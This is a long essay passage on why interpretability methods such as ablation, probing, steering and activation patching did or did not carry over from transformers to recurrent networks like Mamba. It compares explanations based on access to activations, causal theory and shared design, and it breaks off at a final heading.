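Among these cases, Bau, Zhu and colleagues were the first to tie their method explicitly to causal theory, in *GAN Dissection* (2018). They studied networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches and kitchens, and first looked for units that were active wherever a tree appeared. They pointed out that a unit that correlates with an object might not cause it, so they forced groups of units off, which removed trees, and on, which added them. They then measured the average amount of tree in the picture with the units on, minus the average with them off. They called this the average causal effect and took the definition from Pearl and the statistician Paul Holland. In March 2020, the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* listed several causal frameworks for image generators.

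Researchers studying language models began tying these methods to causal theory in 2020. Vig and colleagues based their study of gender bias on Pearl's mediation analysis, which they described as unexplored for deep language models. They also classed Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 experiment as a causal approach. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts intervened on BERT, a transformer, and compared its causal dynamics with those of an algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and others developed this approach into interchange interventions, which they grounded in the theory of causal abstraction.

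*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers with the first use of activation patching on neural networks. Anyone might think of setting a unit to zero to see what breaks, but patching answers a more specific question, which mediation analysis had already defined for drugs and patients. The theory plausibly suggested the experiment. The 2021 study also used interchange interventions on a transformer and a recurrent network, so people who had the theory in mind made at least one early move between architectures.

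Later users of patching did not necessarily share that background. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how it became the name of a community that studied language models. Many members of this community came from outside language research and shared results on blogs and forums. They compared their work to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. One popular guide to the field attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although the method was introduced in 2020.

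Researchers in mechanistic interpretability were using causal experiments while paying little attention to causal theory. The strictest definition of the term requires a claim about causes, but Saphra and Wiegreffe judge that current research under that name "rarely makes reference to causality", and that many researchers use the term for any inspection of a model's internals. They do not support this judgement with a count of papers. They also observe that causal tests support recent claims about attention heads more often than they supported earlier ones.

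Some later papers use more explicitly causal language. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points to newer "causal attribution frameworks" that learn gates over attention heads to find which help and which interfere. Voita and colleagues had also learned gates over heads, but called it pruning. In 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues based their account of which interpretability claims generalise on causality, and the study of a speech and text model treated patching and causal mediation analysis as the same thing. These papers are too few to show that the field as a whole has changed, especially as there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues were still arguing for causal reasoning in 2026, which suggests that it was not yet standard.

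### Theory as motive and theory as justification

Researchers took up causal theory too late for it to explain the early spread of ablation. Ablation had reached feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and attention heads by 2019, and Mozer, Giulianelli, Lakretz, Voita and their co-authors cited no causal theory. They wanted smaller networks, models of brain damage, or an account of how networks handle grammar. Access to activations made all of these projects possible.

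Missing citations are imperfect evidence of what researchers had in mind. Lakretz and colleagues clearly had the concept of causation, since they tested what they called the "causal effect" of certain units. A supporter of the causal-theory explanation could say that they applied the theory informally. But if the theory is only the everyday idea that removing a cause removes its effect, every experimenter has it, so it cannot explain why ablation spread further than other methods. Most early users of ablation show no sign of having relied on the formal work of Pearl and Woodward.

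Causal theory can explain why ablation worked even if it motivated nobody. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure compares the network's error under two settings of one variable, αᵢ, while the other weights and the training examples stay the same. That difference in error is what Woodward means by an effect. The same idea explains Mozer and Smolensky's result with four inputs. The second input correlated with the right answer, as a barometer needle correlates with storms without causing them. The network had given it a sizeable weight, but removing it changed almost nothing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues later showed how to describe ablation formally, using a causal model with only three variables.

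Old experiments are easy to redescribe in new terms, so this reply is convincing only if the theory also rules some experiments out. The two studies of attention heads show that it does. Woodward's condition M4 requires an intervention to leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged. Michel and colleagues met this condition by removing heads from a finished model. Voita and colleagues kept training the model while the gates closed, and they noticed that some functions moved to the remaining heads. Their experiment therefore measures how well a model can adapt to having fewer heads rather than how much each head contributed to the original model.

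With further training, Voita and colleagues could remove more than half the heads in a translation model and lose no more than 0.25 BLEU points. Michel and colleagues did not retrain and, as one would expect, could remove fewer heads, only about 20 per cent, before translations became noticeably worse. The models and languages were also different, so retraining may not account for the whole gap. Both teams had full write access, so access alone gives no reason to interpret their results differently.

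Good experimenters often follow the rules that causal theory states. Voita and colleagues, for example, took a similar precaution without citing any theory. In their main experiment, they froze the decoder, the part of the model that produces the translation, so that it could not compensate for the missing encoder heads. Lakretz and colleagues likewise removed backup units together.

The chronology is evidence against causal theory having motivated ablation's spread, but the theory could still justify the method. That justification would not by itself explain the spread, since unsound methods can become popular too. It would help explain it if researchers kept using ablation because its results held up. There is some evidence that they did. Lakretz and colleagues reproduced their main findings in networks trained from different random starting weights, and Michel and colleagues found that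 the attention heads that mattered most on one set of texts tended to matter on another. Showing that this reliability drove the spread would require comparing ablation with methods that relied on the same access to activations but gave less dependable results.

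## Do methods with the same access but no causal claim carry over as well?

Probing and steering carried over from transformers to newer recurrent networks with little modification, as the access explanation predicts. The conclusions researchers draw from probes have carried over less well than the probes themselves, which gives causal theory some support. A third explanation is that transformers and the newer recurrent networks share design features that several of these methods depend on.

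### Four ways to study one behaviour

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They then used probes to look for the correct answer inside the models. The table shows how three other methods could address the same behaviour.

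| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the text | Replaces "Alice" with "Bob" and compares the answers | Outputs | The total effect of the name |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to predict the correct answer from activations | Reading | Whether the activations contain the correct answer |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations to push answers towards the truth | Reading and writing | How far that vector moves the output |
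| Patching | Copies an activation from the "Alice" run into the "Bob" run | Reading and writing | How much of the name's effect passes through that activation |

Two other methods also read activations without changing them. The tuned lens converts a layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, and similarity measures score how alike two sets of activations are.

Steering and patching need the same access to activations, so access cannot explain any difference in how well they carry over. Changing the input text is also a useful comparison because it supports a causal claim without that access.

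### Recurrent networks against matched transformers

Paulo and colleagues compared recurrent language models with transformers of similar size. They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to BTLM, a transformer with about 3 billion weights that was trained on the same text. They also compared RWKV to the transformer Llama 2, both with about 7 billion weights.

For the probing experiment, they made "Alice" and "Bob" versions of Mamba and BTLM for eleven tasks, such as judging sentiment and adding numbers. They trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", which the model had learned to answer wrongly. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

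| Type of probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Another method, logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements, scored 0.76 on Mamba. Its reported score of 0.52 on BTLM is probably a mistake, because BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71 in the longer version of the paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024).

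Mamba's small lead comes from a single pair of models, so it doesn't show that recurrent networks are easier to probe. The two models' similar scores across tasks are more informative. Averaged over the probing methods, both models scored 0.92 on sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring and modular addition. Paulo and colleagues also used the probes' outputs to detect when a model was answering in a "Bob" context. Scores on this test were slightly lower for Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than for BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

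The steering experiment used multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and refusal. Each question appeared once with the answer that displays the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector for a layer was the difference between two averages:

steering vector = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Paulo and colleagues added multiples of this vector, usually between −3 and 3, to the residual stream and reported the change in the most responsive layer. The probability of a behaviour changed by up to 0.15 in Mamba, for answers that expressed a survival instinct, and by up to 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Among the larger models, some effects were smaller but more consistent across layers in RWKV than in Llama 2.

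Recurrent networks also have a hidden state that researchers can steer. Adding a steering vector to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of steering each separately, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. In one demonstration, a single change to RWKV's state just before its reply made it tell a story in French about dogs.

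Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools they examined largely worked "out-of-the-box" on recurrent networks, with results similar but not identical to those on transformers. They did not test patching, so comparing it with these tools requires other studies. Still, if a method needed a causal definition to run well on a new architecture, probes and steering vectors should have had more trouble.

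### Shared design as a third explanation

The tuned lens also worked on recurrent networks, and the reason has little to do with either access or causation. The lens relies on the residual stream. Let hₖ be the stream before layer k, and let Fₖ(hₖ) be what that layer adds. If n is the last layer, the model's scores for the possible next tokens are:

scores = N(hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ) + … + Fₙ(hₙ)) W

Here N rescales the vector to a standard size, and W converts it into one score per token. The logit lens, an older method, computes N(hₖ)W, which leaves out everything that layer k and later layers add. The tuned lens first replaces hₖ with Aₖhₖ + bₖ. Researchers train Aₖ and bₖ for each layer so that the resulting prediction comes close to the model's final one.

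Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers gave worse predictions than RWKV's. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same weights to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which makes an early-layer lens return the input token instead of the next one.

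They remark that the method conceptually depends only on "pre-norm residual blocks". In this design, each layer rescales its own copy of the stream before processing it, then adds the result to the original stream. An early activation is an unfinished version of the final sum, so it makes sense to decode both in the same way. In a network whose layers replace their input, a researcher could have full access to the activations and still have no reason to expect an early layer to resemble the last one.

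This dependence doesn't separate transformers from recurrent networks. The tuned lens was partly inspired by earlier work on ResNets, image classifiers that also have residual connections. The original transformer rescaled the stream after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues say in the longer version of their paper that it is unclear whether the reasoning behind the lens applies to that design. The lens may therefore suit Mamba better than it suits some transformers.

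The architectures' shared design may also explain some of the other results. Paulo and colleagues' probes read from the residual stream, and their main steering experiments added vectors to it, so we can't tell from their study how much was due to access and how much to the shared design. Ablation also benefits from the residual stream, because when one layer contributes nothing, the sum still carries the other layers' outputs forward. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of Mamba's layers with little loss of accuracy on the task they studied, and they found the same robustness in GPT-2.

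Shared design explains only part of this history, though. A shared residual stream explains why the tuned lens and the patching of single connections between layers worked on Mamba. But people could set a unit to zero in almost any network, and by 2019 researchers had already probed and ablated an ordinary LSTM with no residual stream.

### Software that exposes activations

The software for these experiments is good evidence for the access explanation, because the same code supports methods with very different aims. NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, gives researchers access to the inputs and outputs of every module in a network written in the widely used framework PyTorch, whether its architecture is standard or custom. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to 10, which reversed the meaning of the model's output. The code doesn't require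 the user to specify what effect the change is meant to estimate.

Users of pyvene, the library by Wu and colleagues, can replace an activation (patching), add something to it (steering) or record it (to collect data for a probe) by changing the type of intervention.

Developers have also adapted existing tools to Mamba. Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* ports the transformer library TransformerLens, keeping its functions and adding access points for the hidden state after each token. A worked example patches this state between two prompts that differ in whether Emma or Shelby gives someone an apple. TransformerLens now covers more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Its support for Mamba is still experimental, and its main benchmark suite leaves out state space models because of what the documentation calls "transformer-shaped assumptions".

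Practical access also influences which models people study. A survey of 184 interpretability papers found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though more capable open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who conducted the survey, suggest that engineering barriers were part of the reason.

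Software can make an activation available without making it comparable to the corresponding activation in another architecture. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes an easy mistake to make with Mamba. A layer in the standard code returns its own output and, separately, the residual stream from before that output was added. Someone who records only the residual stream is one layer behind. The recorded vector differed from the correct one by 31 per cent of the correct vector's size in the middle of the network and by over 90 per cent at either end. If the researcher then intervenes on the correct vector, the probe and the intervention use different vectors, and the code gives no warning.

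### What a probe does not establish

A supporter of the causal-theory explanation can accept that probes carry over, but reply that they only measure what an activation contains, not whether the network uses it. On this view, it is unsurprising that probes run on Mamba, since a measuring tool can be expected to work in a new setting.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's work on Mamba shows the difference. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, to compare what each token added to a layer's hidden state with the state at other tokens. The lasting information seemed to enter the state one token after each name. Either an earlier layer or this layer's convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, could have moved the names forward, and the similarity scores fitted both explanations. They then replaced the convolution's inputs with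 corrupted values, separately for each relative position, and the results favoured the convolution.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that a conclusion from probing could fail to carry over even between two versions of Mamba. In both versions, gates control how strongly each token changes the hidden state. Each channel has its own gate in Mamba-1, while each group of channels, called a head, shares one in Mamba-2. The gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang ablated the units whose gates responded most selectively to that marker.

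In Mamba-1, the probe had found units that affected the model's predictions. Ablating them in the smallest model raised the prediction error just after the start of the text by 3.76 nats more than ablating a random set of the same size did. Each additional nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

The selected heads also mattered in Mamba-2, but a second set, which shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect. Changing the gate signal that the probe measured altered the error by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the same heads' output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The probe ran equally well on both versions, but its result identified the responsible units with some confidence only in Mamba-1. By the strictest standard of portability, the probe did not carry over. Ablation revealed the problem, but it couldn't single out one set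 of heads as the mechanism either.

The gap between reading a feature from activations and using it to change behaviour also exists within transformers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) turned probes and lenses into interventions by converting an edited reading back into an activation. Across the four transformers tested, success varied between features and models. The paper cites earlier work that named part of the difficulty the "predict/control discrepancy", meaning that the features that best predict a behaviour are often not the ones that change it. This weakness of probes is therefore not specific to new architectures, but it makes their causal interpretation harder to transfer.

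### Probing against patching in one model

Jiang probed a Mamba model with 130 million weights and Pythia, a transformer of similar size, but reports patching only for Mamba. In one task, Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In another, Dyck-2, it reads two types of bracket and outputs how many are still open.

Mamba's final layer was highly readable. Probes recovered the answer with 97.9 per cent accuracy on Parity and 99.0 per cent on Dyck-2. Jiang then removed the direction that each probe used. If w is a vector of length one in that direction, the edited activation is:

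h′ = h − (h · w)w

The change reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by only 0.02 per cent on Parity and 0.67 per cent on Dyck-2.

Patching had a much larger effect. Jiang took pairs of inputs with different answers and copied only one token's residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, just after the second-to-last layer. This closed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the two runs' scores for the clean answer on Parity and 98.4 per cent on Dyck-2.

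Jiang rejects the conclusion that the probe had found information the model didn't use and that patching had found the real cause, because the edit did not remove the information. In the small networks Jiang trained for the study, a new probe trained on the edited activations reached almost exactly the original accuracy. Suppose a network stores the answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so both a new probe and the rest of the network can still get the answer from the second copy.

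Jiang therefore removed one direction, trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated the process up to 256 times. Mamba then lost 89 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on Parity, compared with about 1 per cent when 256 random directions were removed. For Pythia, the losses were 71 and 2 per cent. Both models therefore did use the information that the probes could read. On Dyck-2, removing even a single direction at another depth, four layers before the end, led to a 46 per cent loss for Mamba.

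The mistaken conclusion came from an intervention, even though Jiang had write access to the correct activation. The ablation ran as planned but did not set the quantity under study to "absent". Causal theory requires an intervention to change the intended variable, and it took another probe to show that this one had not. Probing can therefore help check an intervention, although a probe alone does not establish a cause.

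The high recovery from patching also calls for caution, because the patch copied the whole vector, including every copy of the answer, and only one layer remained before the output. The result shows that this vector was nearly sufficient to determine the answer, but not which part of the vector the model used or where the computation happened.

Jiang repeated the removal experiment on small transformers, two versions of Mamba, and two older kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. On Parity and a task about reordering three objects, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost 78 to 98 per cent of their above-chance accuracy. The exception was Mamba on Parity, which lost 46 per cent on average, with large differences between training runs. In one run, the model still solved the task even though the removal left no readable trace of the answer. So the test was informative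 across five architectures, but Jiang had built the LSTMs and GRUs with residual connections and the same kind of rescaling, so this comparison doesn't rule out shared design either.

### Steering is also an intervention

Steering changes an activation and measures the result, so one could count its success on Mamba as a success for causal theory. Bhalla and colleagues observe that researchers use similar operations to steer a model and to test whether a feature is a cause. The change of 0.15 in Mamba's behaviour is the probability with the vector added minus the probability without it, which is a causal effect.

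However, the effect of adding that vector may differ from the activation's contribution when the model runs normally. Suppose activations along one direction average 2 without a behaviour and 5 with it, so the steering vector is 3. Adding it once moves a typical activation without the behaviour from 2 to 5, a value that real prompts produce, so the experiment resembles a patch. Adding it three times moves the activation to 11, which the model may never compute on ordinary text. A large response at 11 shows that the output is sensitive to the vector, but it is weak evidence of how the model normally produces the behaviour.

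Steering effects are also hard to compare in size between architectures. Paulo and colleagues did not scale their vectors to a common length, because activations differ in size between models and vectors of equal length don't have equal effects. Patching has a more natural scale, since each model's clean and corrupted outputs mark the two ends. That scale depends on the choice of prompts, but not on an arbitrary multiplier.

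*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* used ablation to estimate what parts of a Mamba layer contributed, and steering that was meant to improve the model. It used the ablations to help choose which parts to steer, and selected 668 of 768 (87 per cent). It then multiplied these activations by 2 or 5, factors chosen by searching for the best performance. Across seven state space models and six benchmarks, this kind of steering improved performance by an average of 8.27 per cent. Because so many parts were selected, the ablations did little to narrow down where the important computation took place.

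So steering and patching differ mainly in the question researchers use them to answer and in how they choose the new activation value. This weakens the causal-theory explanation somewhat. If steering carried over because it is an intervention, then every other way of changing an activation carried over for the same reason, and the theory no longer explains why patching in particular should spread.

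### Changing only the text

Replacing "Alice" with "Bob" in a prompt works on any language model that accepts text, even a commercial one whose interface doesn't expose activations. A causal method can therefore be very portable without access to a network's internals.

Prompting can also be useful for controlling a model. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with interventions on activations, on open-ended prompts about subjects such as travel and poetry. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better. For someone who only wants a different answer, changing the prompt may be enough.

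This case supports the access explanation more than it first appears to. Changing the text is the most portable of the four methods because it requires the least access to the network. Researchers can use its causal definition to interpret the result, but the total effect would mean the same thing whether the replies came from a transformer, a recurrent network or a person.

### The methods that needed rebuilding

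Comparisons between probing, steering and patching have a selection problem, because all of them are already known to work on several architectures. Even if every method that carried over needs only access to activations, that doesn't show that access is the reason, since methods that didn't carry over may have needed only the same access. A better test would list the methods used on transformers, try each one on a new architecture and count the failures. Paulo and colleagues tested a selection of methods, most of which relied on the residual stream.

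Attention knockout, which cuts the link between two chosen tokens in a transformer, did not carry over to Mamba unchanged. It is an ablation, so it has both write access and a causal claim, but Mamba has no attention weights to block. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues adapted the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 by drawing on mathematical and experimental connections between state space models and attention. Sharma and colleagues patched the residual stream to study factual recall in Mamba, which required no such conversion.

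This difference depends on whether the component that a method acts on exists in the new architecture. Neither access nor causal theory explains it very well, since both methods use activations and make a causal claim. A supporter of causal theory could say that the definition of the effect stayed the same and only the variable changed. A supporter of access could say that there was no attention weight to overwrite. Both replies are correct, but they also apply to any method that someone rebuilds.

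Published work probably understates the failures, because researchers have less reason to report that an old method did not work on a new network. Jiang and Zhang are an exception. Before running their study, they predicted that at least three of four other measures would identify mostly the same units in Mamba as their probe, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15 in all seven models. Each measure ran without difficulty, but they identified different units as important.

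The comparison also depends on how broadly one defines a method. "Ablation" covers almost any way of removing a component, while "the tuned lens" is one specific procedure, so comparing the two makes causal methods look more portable than they are. Probing and ablation, both broad families, have worked on feed-forward networks, LSTMs, transformers and Mamba. The tuned lens, which makes no causal claim, moved to Mamba largely unchanged, while attention knockout, an equally specific procedure that makes a causal claim, had to be rebuilt.

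## What happened when patching moved to networks without attention?

Activation patching worked on Mamba with little change, while attention knockout, which cuts the link between two chosen tokens, did not. Mamba is the closest thing to a controlled test of the access and causal-theory explanations. Its weights are public, so researchers can overwrite any activation in it, as they can in an open transformer, and the definitions of total and indirect effects are the same for both. The main difference is how information moves between tokens. However, Mamba also has a residual stream, as transformers do, so it is a poor guide to networks that lack one.

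### Inside a Mamba block

A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. A Mamba layer, or block, replaces both. Let hᵢ be the residual stream at token i as it enters the block. Leaving out an initial rescaling, the steps are:

1. Two weight matrices turn hᵢ into two longer vectors. One is aᵢ = W₁hᵢ, which goes on to the next step. The other, W₂hᵢ, is for the gate in step 4.
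2. A convolution mixes aᵢ with the corresponding vectors of the three tokens before it, using fixed weights. The result passes through a curved function, SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), to give cᵢ.
3. The block updates its state, zᵢ = Aᵢzᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢcᵢ, and reads out sᵢ = Cᵢzᵢ + Dcᵢ. It computes Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ from cᵢ, so each token affects how much of the old state survives.
4. The gate, gᵢ = SiLU(W₂hᵢ), multiplies sᵢ number by number.
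5. A third matrix returns the result to the width of the residual stream, oᵢ = W₃(sᵢ × gᵢ), and the block adds oᵢ to hᵢ.

Information from earlier tokens enters only at the convolution and the state update. If one number in the state is 4, A is 0.5 and the new token contributes 3, that number becomes 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5. A researcher can't tell from the 5 alone that 2 of it is old and 3 is new, whereas attention has a separate weight for every earlier token.

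### Factual recall in Mamba and a transformer

Sharma and colleagues compared the Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In one example, the clean prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball". The corrupted prompt named Pelé instead, which changes the answer to "soccer". They used 400 such facts from six relations, including countries' capitals and companies' headquarters, and measured each patch by the share of the gap it closed:

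indirect effect = (p patched − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

Each p is the probability of the clean answer. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the answer scores 1. The invented Eiffel Tower figures gave a score of 0.62.

Patching the residual stream one layer and one token at a time gave high scores at two sites. The late site was the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. A high score is unsurprising there because the patch restores most of the finished computation. The early site was the last token of the subject ("Jordan"), in the early and middle layers. A high score there is more informative because the words that specify the question come after the subject. Earlier work on GPT models had found the same two sites.

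The match between Mamba and Pythia was weaker inside the layers. Sharma and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once to see a clear pattern in the components. In Pythia, the MLP outputs mattered at the early site but not the late one, which is why researchers associate MLPs with stored facts. No part of the Mamba block behaved like this. The output of the state update, s, had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention. The gate, g, had more effect at the early site, but not much. The block's total output, o, was important at both.

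They ran a path-blocking experiment to find out which route the information took. They restored the clean residual stream at one layer and token, then held s at that token to its corrupted values in every layer. Any remaining effect must have come through another route. They repeated this for g and o. At the subject's last token, before about layer 27, blocking o reduced the effect most, followed by g and then s. The effect of restoring the stream also changed sharply with depth. Up to about layer 46, it was strong only at the subject's last token. In later layers, restoring the stream had almost no effect there but restored the answer completely at the end of the prompt. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

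Sharma and colleagues concluded that the output matrix W₃ has an important role in recalling facts. Blocking o alone can't establish this, since o depends on s and g and blocking it blocks both. They therefore subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o, and found that a large effect remained at the early site. But the block multiplies s by g, so their separate effects needn't add up to their joint effect. Suppose s is 2 and g is 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring s raises the product from 1 to 2, restoring g raises it to 3, and restoring both raises it to 6. The joint gain of 5 exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 2, although no output matrix is involved. The remaining effect could therefore partly reflect this multiplication.

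### Where fact edits worked

Editing the model's weights provided another test of the output matrix. The edits used ROME, which changes one fact by altering one weight matrix. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v. To make the model answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron leads, ROME takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as k and searches for a v that produces the new answer. It then adds a rank-one matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k is approximately v.

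In transformers, ROME edits a matrix in the MLP. Mamba has no MLP, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of three matrices, W₁, W₂ (the gate matrix) and W₃, in every layer, on 2,000 facts. They scored each edit on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it survived rewording, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits to any of the three matrices could score well over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to W₃ did best overall. Edits to W₁ in early layers often failed when the researchers reworded the question, and edits to W₂ suddenly became unreliable in some middle layers.

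This supports their view of W₃, but also shows the limits of using patching to guide edits. The gate's effects, though weak, were concentrated at the subject's last token, as an MLP's are, so the patching results could have suggested editing W₂. Earlier research on transformers had likewise found that the best places to edit are not always where patching has the strongest effect.

### Why attention knockout did not carry over

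In a transformer, each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights. A researcher can stop token t from receiving information from an earlier token k by setting the score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Other tokens can still receive information from k, and t can still receive it from other tokens.

At first sight, Mamba allows something similar. The state update is linear once the values of A, B and C are known, so one can calculate exactly how much of sₜ came from cₖ:

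contribution of cₖ to sₜ = Cₜ × Aₜ × Aₜ₋₁ × … × Aₖ₊₁ × Bₖ × cₖ

Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this amount from sₜ. Mamba could often still refer to token k when copying text or recalling facts.

This is because the convolution spans four tokens, so information from aₖ goes into cₖ₊₁, cₖ₊₂ and cₖ₊₃ as well as cₖ. Subtracting the contribution of cₖ leaves the contributions of the other three in the state, and each carries some information about token k. Those three also determine the values of A, B and C at their own steps, so token k affects how the state changes there too.

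SiLU also makes it difficult to subtract the leaked information. Suppose the convolution adds 1 from the blocked token to 1 from the others. The output is SiLU(2), or about 1.76. Without the blocked token it would be SiLU(1), or about 0.73, so the blocked token accounts for 1.03. But the blocked token alone would also have given 0.73. The two answers would agree if SiLU were a straight line through zero, but because it is curved, the blocked token's share depends on what the other tokens contribute.

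They therefore used a coarser intervention, replacing aₖ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text before it reached the convolution. This removes information specific to token k from everything later in that layer. They applied it to windows of ten layers on 700 facts and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability by up to half in the early and middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it most in two separate ranges, the early layers and layers 43 to 48. The early drop is plausible because the model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can recognise the name. The later drop suggests that the model then passes information about the subject to later tokens, which fits the strong effects of s at the late site.

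The substitute could not show where that information went, because it blocks information from token k to every later token. If the answer changes, the missing information may normally reach the last token directly from k or through a token in between. Work on GPT models had separated these possibilities by cutting only the links to the last token, but with the substitute, Sharma and colleagues could make no strong claim about the last token's role in Mamba.

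### Name recall and the links between layers

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had more success with single connections, because they studied connections between layers. The model's task was to supply the missing name at the end of a two-sentence text. In one example, the friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the right continuation is "Lucas". The smallest Mamba model that was good at this task had 370 million weights and 48 layers, and was right about 96 per cent of the time.

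The researchers first replaced the input of one layer at one token with its value from a corrupted prompt. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most, and they also stood out when the researchers set each layer's output to zero. These tests didn't show whether the two layers move information between tokens or process each token separately. To find out, the researchers put corrupted values into the convolution of every layer, which removed the useful information that passes between tokens. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They repeated this for different sentence templates and ways of corrupting the names. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them. So layer 0 usually matters for what it does to each token separately.

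Layer 39's convolution moves each name one position forward, so in a list that begins "Isaac, Lucas" the state receives "Isaac" at the comma. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could show this because, before the SiLU nonlinearity is applied, the convolution is a sum with one term for each relative position, and each term can be replaced separately. The term for three tokens back was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the convolution reached only two tokens back.

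To replace one name with another, researchers subtracted the first name's average activation from the state's input and added the second's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but worked much less well in the second sentence, where names appear again.

They could also patch the link from one layer to a later one, by subtracting and adding terms in the residual stream. Counting the initial embedding and the final output, a 48-layer model has 1,225 such links. Testing them separately would take one run of the model per link, so they estimated all the effects together from the gradient of the score. They traced this shortcut to Michel and colleagues' measure for pruning attention heads. They kept the smallest set of links that gave 85 per cent accuracy, then looked inside the layers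 and removed parts that did not help. The final circuit was right 88 per cent of the time on new prompts.

### Separable parts

Subtraction worked for links between layers but failed for links between tokens, even with the same architecture and the same access to activations. This is because each layer's output is added to the residual stream as a separate term, while a token's contribution passes through SiLU together with those of its neighbours.

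| What the researcher wants to change | In a transformer | In Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream at one token | One vector | One vector |
| The link from one layer to a later one | A term in a sum | A term in a sum |
| The link from one token to a later one | One attention weight per head | Spread over the convolution, the state and the neighbouring tokens |
| The component associated with stored facts | The output of the MLP | No exact counterpart |

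A part of a network is separable if the network computes its contribution as its own value, which a researcher can replace without directly changing anything else. Ordinary patching carried over to Mamba immediately because the residual stream at a token is such a value. Attention knockout did not, because Mamba has no separately computed attention weights for a researcher to set to zero.

The access explanation does not predict this difference, because Sharma and colleagues could overwrite every activation in the block. Causal theory does better, since it requires an intervention to leave other causes unchanged, which explains why the subtraction was inadequate. But Woodward's conditions and Pearl's equations do not indicate which architectures will have a separate value for each link, so one has to look at the design to find out.

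Causal theory suggests a way to block a link that has no value of its own. A researcher could run the block a second time with aₖ replaced, then copy only sₜ from that run into the original one. Every other token would keep its usual output, so only the link from k to t in that layer would change. This path-specific intervention would include the leak through the convolution without anyone having to calculate its size. Researchers could therefore isolate a link even without separable parts, but they would need an extra run of the block for each blocked token, and the result would not show how much of the effect came from the convolution and how much from the state.

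### A knockout for Mamba

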